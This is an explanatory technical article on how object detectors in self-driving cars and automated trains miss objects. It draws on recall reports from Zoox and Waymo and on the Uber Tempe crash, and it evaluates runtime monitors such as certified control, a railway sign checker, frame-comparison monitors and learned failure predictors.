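# Unrecognised Objects in Safety-Critical AI Perception: Runtime Monitors, Environment Ontologies and Test Generation

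## What it means for a perception system to miss an object

The perception system of an automated train, car or aircraft turns raw sensor data into a list of nearby objects, with the type and position of each. Its main component is usually an object detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples to find objects in camera images or in point clouds (sets of distance measurements from a laser scanner, or lidar). The software that steers and brakes works from this list of objects. If a person is standing on the track but is missing from the list, no later step will trigger the brakes.

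Detectors make two kinds of error. A false detection is a reported object that is absent or has the wrong class. A miss is an object that is present and relevant but does not appear in the detector's output. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the perception system's outputs while the vehicle runs, can examine a false detection because it appears in the output, but engineers have to look for misses by other means.

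### How a detector produces its list

The network receives a camera image as a grid of colour values. Its successive layers compute increasingly abstract features, such as edges, then textures, then shapes that resemble wheels or heads. The last layers output many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and a score between 0 and 1 for every class on a list that the developers fix before training. In many designs, a clean-up step then deletes duplicate boxes that overlap heavily, so that one person is not reported several times. Finally, the system deletes every box whose best score is below a confidence threshold. It outputs the remaining boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, as the detected objects.

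The score is often unreliable as a probability, although it looks like one. A network can give a wrong answer a score of 0.95, and answers scored 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

An object can drop out of this process at more than one point. The threshold may delete a box that the network produced for the object, in which case a lower threshold would bring it back. The network may also never produce a usable candidate, which no threshold can fix. This second failure is a particular risk for an unknown object, meaning one whose type is not on the class list. Training penalises the network for boxes where the labels show nothing, so an unlabelled mattress in a training image counts as background and the network learns to output nothing there.

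### The four outcomes, precision and recall

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They usually count a match when the class agrees and the two boxes overlap enough; a common rule requires the shared area to be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover together. Four outcomes are possible:

- True positive: the detector reports an object that is there.
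- False positive: the detector reports an object that is absent, or gives it the wrong class. This is the false detection.
- False negative: an object is there and the detector does not report it. This is the miss.
- True negative: nothing is there and the detector reports nothing.

True negatives are of little use in evaluating detection because an image contains countless places where no box belongs. Testers therefore rely on precision and recall, which ignore true negatives. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct. Recall is the share of objects present that the detector reports, and the miss rate is one minus recall.

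Suppose a set of railway images contains 100 people near the track, and a detector gives the following results at three thresholds (the numbers are invented).

| Threshold | Boxes reported | Right | False | People missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 43 | 95% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 19 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 150 | 93 | 57 | 7 | 62% | 93% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 lets the detector find 36 more people but also adds 54 false boxes. At the middle setting, a filter that removed every false box would raise precision from 90% to 100% but leave recall at 81%.

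A single recall figure can also hide large differences between groups. The 81 people found at the middle setting might consist of 79 out of 80 who stood upright in daylight and 2 out of 20 who crouched at dusk. The miss rate for the crouching people would then be 90%, so a miss rate is meaningful only for a stated kind of object under stated conditions. It also depends on whether the testers count images or encounters. A detector runs many times per second, and tracking software can bridge a gap of one or two frames. A miss is dangerous when it persists for the whole approach. Misses tend to persist because whatever made the person hard to detect in one frame is usually still present in the next.

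### Which error is the dangerous one

Whether a low detection threshold is the cautious choice depends on how the vehicle responds to the object. For example, if a train reads lineside signals by camera and the detector misses a stop signal, the train runs on into a section of track that another train may occupy. If the detector reports a stop signal that does not exist, the train brakes and loses time.

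The consequences are reversed for a signal that means "track free". A miss leaves the train standing, which is a nuisance, while a false detection sends it forward without permission. A designer would therefore want a low detection threshold for the stop signal and a high one for "track free". If the system reports a stop signal as "track free", it misses one class and falsely detects the other. Unlike a simple miss, this error produces a detection that a monitor can check.

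Like a stop signal, a person, vehicle or piece of debris in the path requires braking, so missing one is normally a worse error than detecting one that isn't there. Needless braking also carries some danger, because passengers fall during emergency stops and, on a road, the car behind may not stop in time.

### Four failures that look alike from outside

At least four different failures inside an automated car can make it drive into something. They look the same to a bystander but need different remedies.

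The simplest case is a detector missing a kind of object it is meant to report. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, notified the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of such a defect. If a person lay right beside a stopped or barely moving Zoox vehicle, the vehicle could in rare cases move off "without continuing to detect" that person. A robotaxi's detector must report people, but a person lying beside the vehicle is in an unusual posture and place.

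More pictures of people would not help with an unknown object. Heavy smoke is close to being one, since it has no clear outline to draw a box around and is seldom in a detector's class list. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into smoke at an active fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with cones. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, it braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee then instructed it to reverse. Nobody was hurt. Smoke also hides the people and vehicles behind it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which would also cover a fault in the response.

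A perception system can also detect an object, and even include it in its output list, but give it the wrong class. The standard example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car with Uber's developmental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of findings by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, traces the sequence from the car's log. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system classed her as a vehicle and did not register that she was moving. Over the next seconds, as the lidar repeatedly detected her, the system changed her class between car, bicycle and "other". It restarted its tracking at each change, so it never built up the history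 of positions it needed to compute that she was walking into the car's lane.

WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. That was about 4.4 seconds after the first radar return. WNYC also quoted the agency's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its later software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it fits the sequence of events, since the sensors had supplied the data in time. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such failures, was watching a video. In scoring, a pedestrian classed as a bicycle counts as two errors,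 a missed pedestrian and a false bicycle. The car could still have avoided her under any class if the software had kept one continuous track.

Finally, the system may recognise the object and respond with the wrong action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a recall of 3,791 vehicles by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. A better detector would not have prevented this incident. Nor would it have fixed the defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), where Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm.

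### Closed lanes: a case with mixed causes

Real incidents do not always fit a single type of failure. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". This is a recognition failure, but it is unclear whether the detector reported no sign or reported one without the right meaning. In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning failure, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It did not say which cause applied to which of the seven events. The software update addressed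 both causes and also made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

Waymo's corrective action after the May incidents did not prevent more in November. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the DMV stressed that the November incidents followed the corrective action, and that it wants evidence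 that the cars can both detect construction zones and respond to them.

Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives the affected fleet as 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. At the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall follows a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the car obeyed the officer until something temporarily blocked its view of him. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a weaker source, adds that the car had stopped as instructed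 and then rolled forward once the officer was out of sight. If so, the detector was correct in every frame, and the failure lay in what the software retained after the officer disappeared from view.

Calculating miss rates from the thirteen incidents in the spring and eleven in the autumn would require the number of closures that Waymo's cars met in the same weeks, including those they handled properly. The incidents do show that a repair aimed at one set of closures did not reliably work on the next set.

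### What a system has to cope with, and how often it may fail

A detector is expected to work only within its system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system, such as types of road or line, speeds, weather, light and region. Regulators can make the ODD binding. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the California Public Utilities Commission, for example, refers to an expanded ODD that the DMV approved in November 2025. Narrowing the ODD is also the quickest remedy for a failure that developers cannot yet repair. After the flood incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The withdrawal from freeways in November narrowed the ODD too. This method works only for conditions that an operator can know in advance, such as forecast heavy rain or planned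 roadworks, and not for a police roadblock that forms in moving traffic. Developers still need to know what can occur inside the ODD, and some researchers write this down as an environment ontology, a formal description of the possible entities, properties and relations.

How often the system may fail is a separate matter. Railway engineers express it as a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a function may produce a given dangerous situation. For the most demanding safety level, the European signalling standard EN 50129 sets a rate below one in 100 million hours per function, or one dangerous failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous operation. To translate such a rate into a miss rate one has to know how often the object turns up. Suppose that a train meets a person on the track once in 10,000 hours, and that no other safeguard exists. Then

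tolerable miss rate = tolerable hazard rate ÷ encounter rate = 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴,

or one missed encounter in 10,000. The invented detector above missed 7 people in 100 at its most sensitive setting. Those were single images, and the miss rate per encounter could be lower, but the distance is still very large.

The calculation assumes that somebody has thought of the encounter. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm reaches its limits. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and developers are expected to shrink both hazardous groups. They can test and fix the known hazardous scenarios one by one. They have to search for the unknown ones, and then argue that the risk from those they have not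 found is acceptably low.

"Known" in this standard refers to the developers' knowledge of a scenario, not to the detector's class list. A person lying beside a stopped car is a known object but may well have been part of an unknown scenario before the recall. Smoke at a fire scene has been a known scenario for Zoox since June 2026 at the latest, whether or not its detector has a class for smoke. Closed freeway lanes were a known scenario for Waymo from April 2026, and the company had a name for the hazard, a recall and a software update in place, but the scenario was still hazardous in November.

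## Monitors that check reported detections

A detector that misses or invents several objects in every hundred cannot meet a hazard rate of one in 100 million hours on its own. One response is to leave the detector unchanged and add a monitor that checks its output. During operation the monitor has no hand-drawn boxes to compare with, so it can only find errors indirectly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways to do this: comparison with redundant sensors, domain knowledge such as physics or classical image processing, consistency over time, and signals from inside the network. A research group in Düsseldorf built a railway monitor that uses domain knowledge to test whether a reported signal has the geometry its class requires.

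### Certified control

The architecture of the Düsseldorf monitor comes from work on cars. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) starts from three properties that a runtime monitor should have. It should be small enough for formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, let the car drive on when that is safe, and intervene early enough when it is not. The last two are easy to achieve separately, since a monitor could either never intervene or never let the car move. To achieve both, a conventional monitor needs good perception of its own, which in practice means another large neural network that nobody can verify. Even ordinary software takes a lot of work to verify. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, was some 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years.

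Certified control avoids the need for a second perception system by requiring the unverified software to supply evidence for what it reports. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding the lane in a camera image is hard, but once the software has proposed two curves as the lane lines, a short program can test whether they run parallel, lie a lane's width apart and follow bright markings in the image.

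The main controller produces a certificate containing the proposed action, the relevant sensor data as evidence and, if needed, an interpretation of the data, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensor signs its data cryptographically so that a faulty controller cannot alter them. The monitor runs a fixed check on the certificate and passes the action on only if the check succeeds. Safety then depends on the monitor, the sensors, the low-level control and the actuators, so the neural network can fail without endangering the car.

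Jackson and colleagues tested a lane-line certificate on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their monitor caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct detections, for instance where the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. The monitor had 325 lines of code, compared with 1,072 for a simple lane finder that used no machine learning. In a version with signed and time-stamped images, the monitor triggered a stop whenever 0.8 seconds passed without a certificate.

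### The train-sign monitor

Roßbach and Leuschel applied the idea to railway signals in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) and extended the work in a 2025 paper with the same title. Both papers belong to KI-LOK, a German project on testing AI components for railways. The project ran from April 2021 to September 2024, and its partners included the signalling company Hitachi Rail, according to the Düsseldorf group's final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024).

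The project's case study is a self-driving locomotive in a shunting yard. The monitor covers three signals found there. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 ("track free") and Wn7 both allow the train to pass. All three show a pair of semicircular shapes and differ only in the angle of the pair.

YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, finds the signals. For each one, the controller sends the monitor a certificate with the original image, the class and the box. The monitor, or certificate checker, then works in four steps:

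1. It cuts the box out of the image, scales it to 206 by 206 pixels and converts it to greyscale.
2. It finds the contours (the outlines of the shapes in the crop) with a standard routine from OpenCV, an image-processing library, and drops those of unsuitable size.
3. It computes each contour's area, fits a straight line through the contour and takes the angle between that line and the horizontal as the contour's orientation.
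4. It goes through the remaining contours in pairs and accepts the detection if one pair meets all the conditions for the reported class. Otherwise it rejects the detection.

For two contours c₁ and c₂ with area A and orientation σ, the conditions with the tolerances of the prototype are:

- The areas are similar: 0.8·A(c₁) ≤ A(c₂) ≤ 1.2·A(c₁).
- The orientations are similar: 0.8·σ(c₁) ≤ σ(c₂) ≤ 1.2·σ(c₁).
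- Each contour's size lies between 0.1 and 0.3 times the height of the crop, and also between 0.1 and 0.3 times its width (two conditions).
- The contours do not overlap.
- Each orientation is within 90 × 0.2 = 18 degrees of the expected angle, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

The last condition prevents the same pair from passing as both classes, because a stop signal requires an angle of at most 18 degrees and "track free" requires one between 27 and 63 degrees.

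Two of the formulas give odd results as printed. The size conditions compare an area with a length. Taken literally, they would accept only shapes of about 21 to 62 pixels, less than 0.2% of the crop, so the program presumably measures something else. The tolerance for similar orientation is a percentage of the angle, so it is generous near 90 degrees and very tight near 0. The second half of a Wn7 signal may deviate by 18 degrees if the first lies at 90 degrees, but the second half of a stop signal may deviate by only one degree if the first lies at 5. The check is therefore strictest for the stop signal, which is the most dangerous one to reject.

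Roßbach and Leuschel have not yet verified the prototype formally, but they consider doing so feasible because the checker is simple. Such a proof would show that the program applies the conditions correctly, but not that only real signals meet them. In their test, one image that was not a stop signal satisfied every condition for Sh0. A tolerance below 8 degrees would have excluded it, but tightening the tolerance also excludes more real signals.

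Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since one check takes about 0.7 milliseconds and the detector itself needs 2 to 8.

### Results on generated images

No public railway dataset contained these signals, so Roßbach and Leuschel generated their test images. They altered a small number of signal pictures by blurring, darkening, brightening, mirroring, rescaling or adding noise, then pasted one to four at a time onto frames filmed from moving trains. The 2025 test has 45,472 images with 74,935 signs. Three sizes of YOLOv8 processed the images: nano (3.2 million parameters), small (11.2 million) and medium (25.9 million).

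Each cell in the table below gives the value without the checker, then the value with it. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The two "all signs" columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | False detections | Right detections | Recall, published | Recall, all signs | F-score, published | F-score, all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.54 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
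| Small | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.69 |
| Medium | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

The checker removed all but two of 30,619 false detections, which is an excellent result for the task it was built for. The cost in recall is larger than the published figures suggest. Those figures follow if the only signs that count as missed are the ones left over when each detection is set against one sign. For the nano model that leaves 74,935 − 58,003 = 16,932 missed signs, and

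recall without the checker = 40,563 ÷ (40,563 + 16,932) = 0.71,

recall with the checker = 32,902 ÷ (32,902 + 16,932) = 0.66.

This calculation leaves out the signs that the detector reported under the wrong class and the 7,661 correct detections that the checker rejected, although Roßbach and Leuschel describe the latter as new false negatives. If recall is calculated over all 74,935 signs, it falls from 0.54 to 0.44, and the nano model's gain in F-score disappears. The 2023 paper did calculate recall over all signs, and its F-scores fell for the nano and small models and rose by 0.01 for the medium one, which is close to the recomputed 2025 results.

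The recomputed values are not exact either. The evaluation matches each detection to the nearest labelled sign and counts it as correct if the classes agree. Two boxes on one sign therefore count as two correct detections, which makes recall look higher than it is. The rule as described also has no distance limit, so a box on empty background counts as correct if the nearest sign has the same class. If the checker correctly rejected such a box, the table still records a lost detection. The published counts do not show how often either error occurred.

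The checker's benefit depends on the detector. With the nano model, it rejected fewer than one correct detection for every two false ones. With the small model, which made far fewer false detections, it rejected about three correct detections for every false one. Roßbach and Leuschel also point out that a precise detector gains least. They add that the monitor is meant to give assurance about dangerous false detections, not to improve scores.

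The test is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss real signals. The medium model did best on the original test set but found fewer of the pasted signs than the small one. The authors attribute many of the misses to the difference between real training images and generated test images.

### Why a filter cannot find a miss

Recall falls because the checker can reject the detector's reported detections but cannot add new ones. The number of correct detections can therefore stay the same or fall, and the number of signs in the scene is fixed, so recall cannot rise. Signs that the detector missed stay missed, and rejecting a correct detection adds a new miss unless another accepted box covers the same sign.

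The checker cannot find a missed sign because it examines only the parts of the camera image inside the reported boxes. The certificate contains the whole image, so the checker does receive the pixels that show the sign. To find it, the checker would have to search the rest of the image, which Roßbach and Leuschel describe as out of reach for classical image processing. The checker can be small and simple because it does not do this search.

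Engineers could get around this argument by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, so that it reports more objects, and using a checker to filter out false detections. The invented detector from earlier finds 81 of 100 people at a threshold of 0.5 and 93 at 0.2. If a checker removes every false box but also rejects 9% of the correct ones, as with the medium model, about 85 people remain at the lower threshold, a small gain. If it rejects 19%, as with the nano model, only 75 remain, fewer than the 81 found at the higher threshold without a checker. Real results would probably be worse, because the extra detections are often of blurred or dim objects, on which a contour check is also likely to fail.

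The subset argument applies to filters on detections, not to certified control in general. In the original architecture, the certificate supports an action, so the car stops if no certificate arrives. An overlooked obstacle can then make the check fail, for example when the controller has to use lidar points to show that the path is clear. In the railway version, the certificate supports a detection, so if the detector reports nothing, there is no certificate to check and the train carries on.

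Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge that their monitor does not catch missed signs. They leave these to other measures, such as prior knowledge of where signs stand, a thorough environment ontology and systematic test generation.

### The checker in a simulated shunting yard

If the checker wrongly rejects a detected stop signal, it can reduce safety as well as recall, because missing a stop signal is so dangerous. The Düsseldorf group measured this effect when it connected the real detector and checker to a formal model of the yard (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*).

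They wrote the model in B, a formal language based on logic and set theory that railway engineers have long used for signalling software. It describes the track, the signals, the points and the steering system, which the group had earlier verified assuming perfect perception. At each step of the simulation, the program randomly picks a video image that matches the train's position and the current signal. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the checker, if switched on, accepts or rejects the result. The model then moves the train in 75% of steps and changes something in the yard, such as a signal, in the other 25%. A run ends when a dangerous situation arises or the train can go no further.

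The group tested a second safeguard, a shield that ignores detections away from known signal positions and stops the train when an expected signal is not reported. The group ran each combination 500 times.

| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) | False detections passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 |
| Checker, except on stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 |
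| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 |
| Shield, and checker except on stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 |

The perfect safety in the first two rows has no practical value, because the detector reported so many nonexistent stop signals that the train halted almost at once in every run and never reached a real signal. The checker alone removed all the false detections, which let the train move, but more than a third of the runs then ended in danger.

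Adding the checker to the shield reduced the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%. Gruteser and colleagues called this surprising and traced the cause in the recorded runs. The detector correctly reported a signal that allowed the train to pass, and then the signal changed to stop. The detector correctly reported this change too, but the checker rejected the detection. The shield no longer applied once the earlier signal had been detected, so it did not intervene, and the train drove past the stop signal. The checker had turned a correct detection into a dangerous miss, which the subset argument allows.

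They also found situations in which the checker rejected correct stop signals unexpectedly often. The tight orientation tolerance near 0 degrees may contribute to this, although the group does not name it as a cause. When the checker skipped stop signals, the share of safe runs rose back to 80.4%. With 500 runs per setting, chance could explain the difference between 80.4% and 82.8%, but not the drop to 63%. Skipping stop signals removed the harm but also most of the benefit, because this detector's false detections were largely of stop signals.

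The simulation suggests that the checker rejects far more correct detections on video images than on generated ones. With the shield on, turning on the checker reduced correct detections by 77%, from 9,155 to 2,094, while distance travelled fell by only an eighth. On generated images, the checker had rejected 9% to 19% of correct detections.

Results could differ on real journeys, where a miss at one step of an approach in bad light would make a miss at the next more likely. The simulation does not reproduce this effect because it draws a new image at every step. Gruteser and colleagues say that they have not yet simulated real train rides, which would require a railway simulator that responds to the model.

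### Comparing one frame with the next

A filter that checks each frame separately ignores what the detector reported a moment earlier. If the detector reports a person in one frame but not in the next, and the person had no time to leave the scene, the detector has probably missed them. A monitor that compares frames can therefore find a miss using only the detector's output.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, built such a monitor for road scenes. It divides the image into 54 regions and records, for each class, where labelled objects in the training data occur and how large they are there. The monitor raises an alarm when a detection does not fit this record, for example when a traffic light is reported as an impossibly small van. The record also covers where objects disappear. Objects normally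 leave the view at the sides of the image, so the monitor raises an alarm when one vanishes from a region with no recorded disappearances.

Another monitor checks whether an object's class changes between frames. Ordinary tracking software links objects between frames only if their classes match, so if a car is relabelled as a van, the software loses the car and starts tracking a new object. The monitor instead tracks the object by position and appearance, ignoring its class, and then compares the classes assigned to it. This would suit a case like the Tempe crash, where Uber's software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified the pedestrian.

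To test the monitor, Chen and colleagues first planted errors in the hand-made labels of KITTI, a public set of driving scenes. The monitor found 109 of 112 lost objects, with 10 false alarms, and all 180 changes of class, with 2 false alarms. It did worse on objects in the wrong place, finding 27 of 34. They then ran it on the output of a real detector in five scenes and checked the alarms by hand. In total, 685 alarms were justified and 101 were not. Lost objects, or gaps in detection between frames, were by far the most common error the monitor found, accounting for 486 of the justified alarms. Because they checked only the alarms, the figures do not show how many of the detector's misses raised no alarm.

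Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier version, develop the approach further in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*. Spatial abstraction is the record of where objects of each class occur in the training data, and temporal abstraction is the relaxed tracking between frames. They validated the framework on public datasets with open-source detectors and report that it identified most abnormalities of both types.

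An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. Cheng and colleagues note that the vehicle keeps moving after the detector loses an object and before the monitor detects the loss. At ten frames per second, comparing neighbouring frames takes 0.1 seconds, and the 2021 prototype needed up to 0.155 seconds more to compute the result. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in the combined 0.255 seconds.

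A detected object may disappear because something has moved in front of it, as when a Waymo car lost sight of the police officer, rather than because the detector is wrong. An alarm could still help in such cases, because the planning software could then remember the officer's last position and instruction instead of treating the road as clear.

The subset argument still applies to a monitor that compares frames, because the monitor can recover an object only if the detector reported it in at least one of them. The rule for lost objects, for example, needs a detection in an earlier frame. This restriction is serious because the cause of a miss often lasts for a whole approach, and a detector may never report an object of an unknown type. Suppose that a detector returns the same empty lists for a clear track and for a track with a mattress on it. Any monitor that reads only these lists must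 give the same output in both cases, so it either stops the train on clear track or lets it hit the mattress.

A monitor needs another source of information to tell the two apart. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) groups monitors that work independently of the model by whether they read its input, internal representation or output. An object missing from the output may still leave traces in the camera image or the network's internal activations.

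## Monitors that predict misses from the detector's own signals

Several research groups train a second model to estimate from the detector's internal activations whether the detector has just missed an object. They create training examples by running the finished detector on labelled images and recording where it misses objects. The subset argument does not apply to these monitors, most of which give a single result for the whole image, either an alarm or no alarm.

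### Missed signs, bad frames and stray body parts

An early monitor, described by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, did give the location of a suspected miss. They noticed that when their detector missed a traffic sign, its feature maps (grids of activations that roughly keep the image's layout) were usually still strongly active where the sign stood. Their monitor picks out strongly active regions outside the detector's reported boxes, collects 4,640 activation values from each, and uses a small classifier to decide whether the region contains a missed sign.

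At a setting where the monitor caught 80% of the missed signs in Belgian road images, 90% of its alarms were correct in clear weather, 89% in simulated rain and 77% in simulated fog. The 80% counts only missed signs that left an active region, so signs that left none do not lower the monitor's score.

Rahman and colleagues also tried lowering the detector's confidence threshold as an alternative. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in clear weather, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. To reduce the miss rate to 25% in rain or fog, they would have had to accept every box the network proposed.

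Two years later, in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub predicted whether the detector's accuracy on a whole frame would fall below a critical value, but not where in the frame it failed. Their accuracy measure combines misses with false detections and badly placed boxes. The monitor caught 52% to 66% of the frames below that value when training and test images came from the same dataset, and 79% to 82% when they came from different ones.

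The higher figures make the monitor look better than it is. In one of the cross-dataset tests, it caught 81% of the bad frames but had an AUROC of only 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With an AUROC of 0.59, the monitor must have flagged many good frames to catch 81% of the bad ones.

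*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023), from the German driverless-train project safe.trAIn, describes a monitor that uses a detector trained on eight body parts, such as heads, hands and lower legs. The monitor raises an alarm wherever a detected part lies outside every reported person. Across three detector designs and two photo collections, it caught 33% to 44% of the images with a missed person, and 45% to 52% when a single network learned people and parts together.

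A second ordinary person detector, used as the monitor for comparison, caught only 3% to 23% of these images. It also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the gap may come from the settings. The main reason is probably that two networks trained for the same task on the same images tend to miss the same people.

### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Body parts are one way to bring in knowledge that the person detector lacks. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP), use a large general-purpose image network instead. They build and apply their monitor in five steps:

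1. They run YOLOv8 on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and label an image "unsafe" if the detector misses at least one person and "safe" if it finds everyone. All other classes are irrelevant to the label.
2. The monitor takes activations from three levels of YOLOv8, which serve to detect small, medium and large objects, and merges them.
3. DINO, a network that learned from images without any labels, converts the same image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that summarises its content.
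4. Two trainable encoders reduce the YOLOv8 activations and the DINO embedding to vectors of 64 numbers each, here called a and b. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them: s = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the monitor rejects the image. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the threshold on separate images so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones, which gave a value of 0.843.

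Training leaves YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged and adjusts only the parts between them, pushing the score towards 1 for safe images and towards −1 for unsafe ones. Using the cosine is also meant to improve safety, because two unrelated vectors of 64 numbers are almost always close to a right angle. An unfamiliar input should therefore score near 0 and trigger an alarm.

For the images each monitor accepted, the table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found. KNN and ViM are older methods that reject an image when the detector's activations are unlike those on training images without a miss. The six categories below the first row come from COCO-O, a set of pictures that differ from COCO in style or weather.

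| Images | No monitor | KGFP | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Cartoon | 13.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Sketch | 24.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| Painting | 29.7 | 36.2 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Tattoo | 9.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Rain, snow, fog | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Average of the six | 29.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

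The improvement is large on COCO. On COCO-O, KGFP has the best average, but both simpler methods beat it on sketches, and KNN also beats it on handmade objects. The paper's results contradict the claim in its conclusion that recall is also 85% on new visual domains. The automatic alarm for unfamiliar input was also unreliable. KGFP accepted sketches in which the detector had found fewer than a third of the people.

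The cosine contributes little. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier on the same features, recall among accepted images was 83.7% on COCO and unchanged on COCO-O. A classifier using only the DINO embedding reached 69.1% on COCO. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining the two networks and training on labelled misses.

### What the gate rejects

KGFP does not find any additional people. Recall rises from 64.3% to 84.5% because the monitor removes difficult images from the count, and the people in those images still need some other protection. The two figures put a lower limit on how many people this concerns. If q is the share of all people who appear in accepted images, the people found there cannot outnumber the people found overall:

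0.845 × q ≤ 0.643, so q ≤ 0.76.

At least 24% of the people were therefore in rejected images. The share is exactly 24% only if the detector found nobody in those images. If it found 40% of the people there, the rejected images contained 45% of everyone in the test. The share of images rejected is probably lower, since a crowded image is more likely to include a miss.

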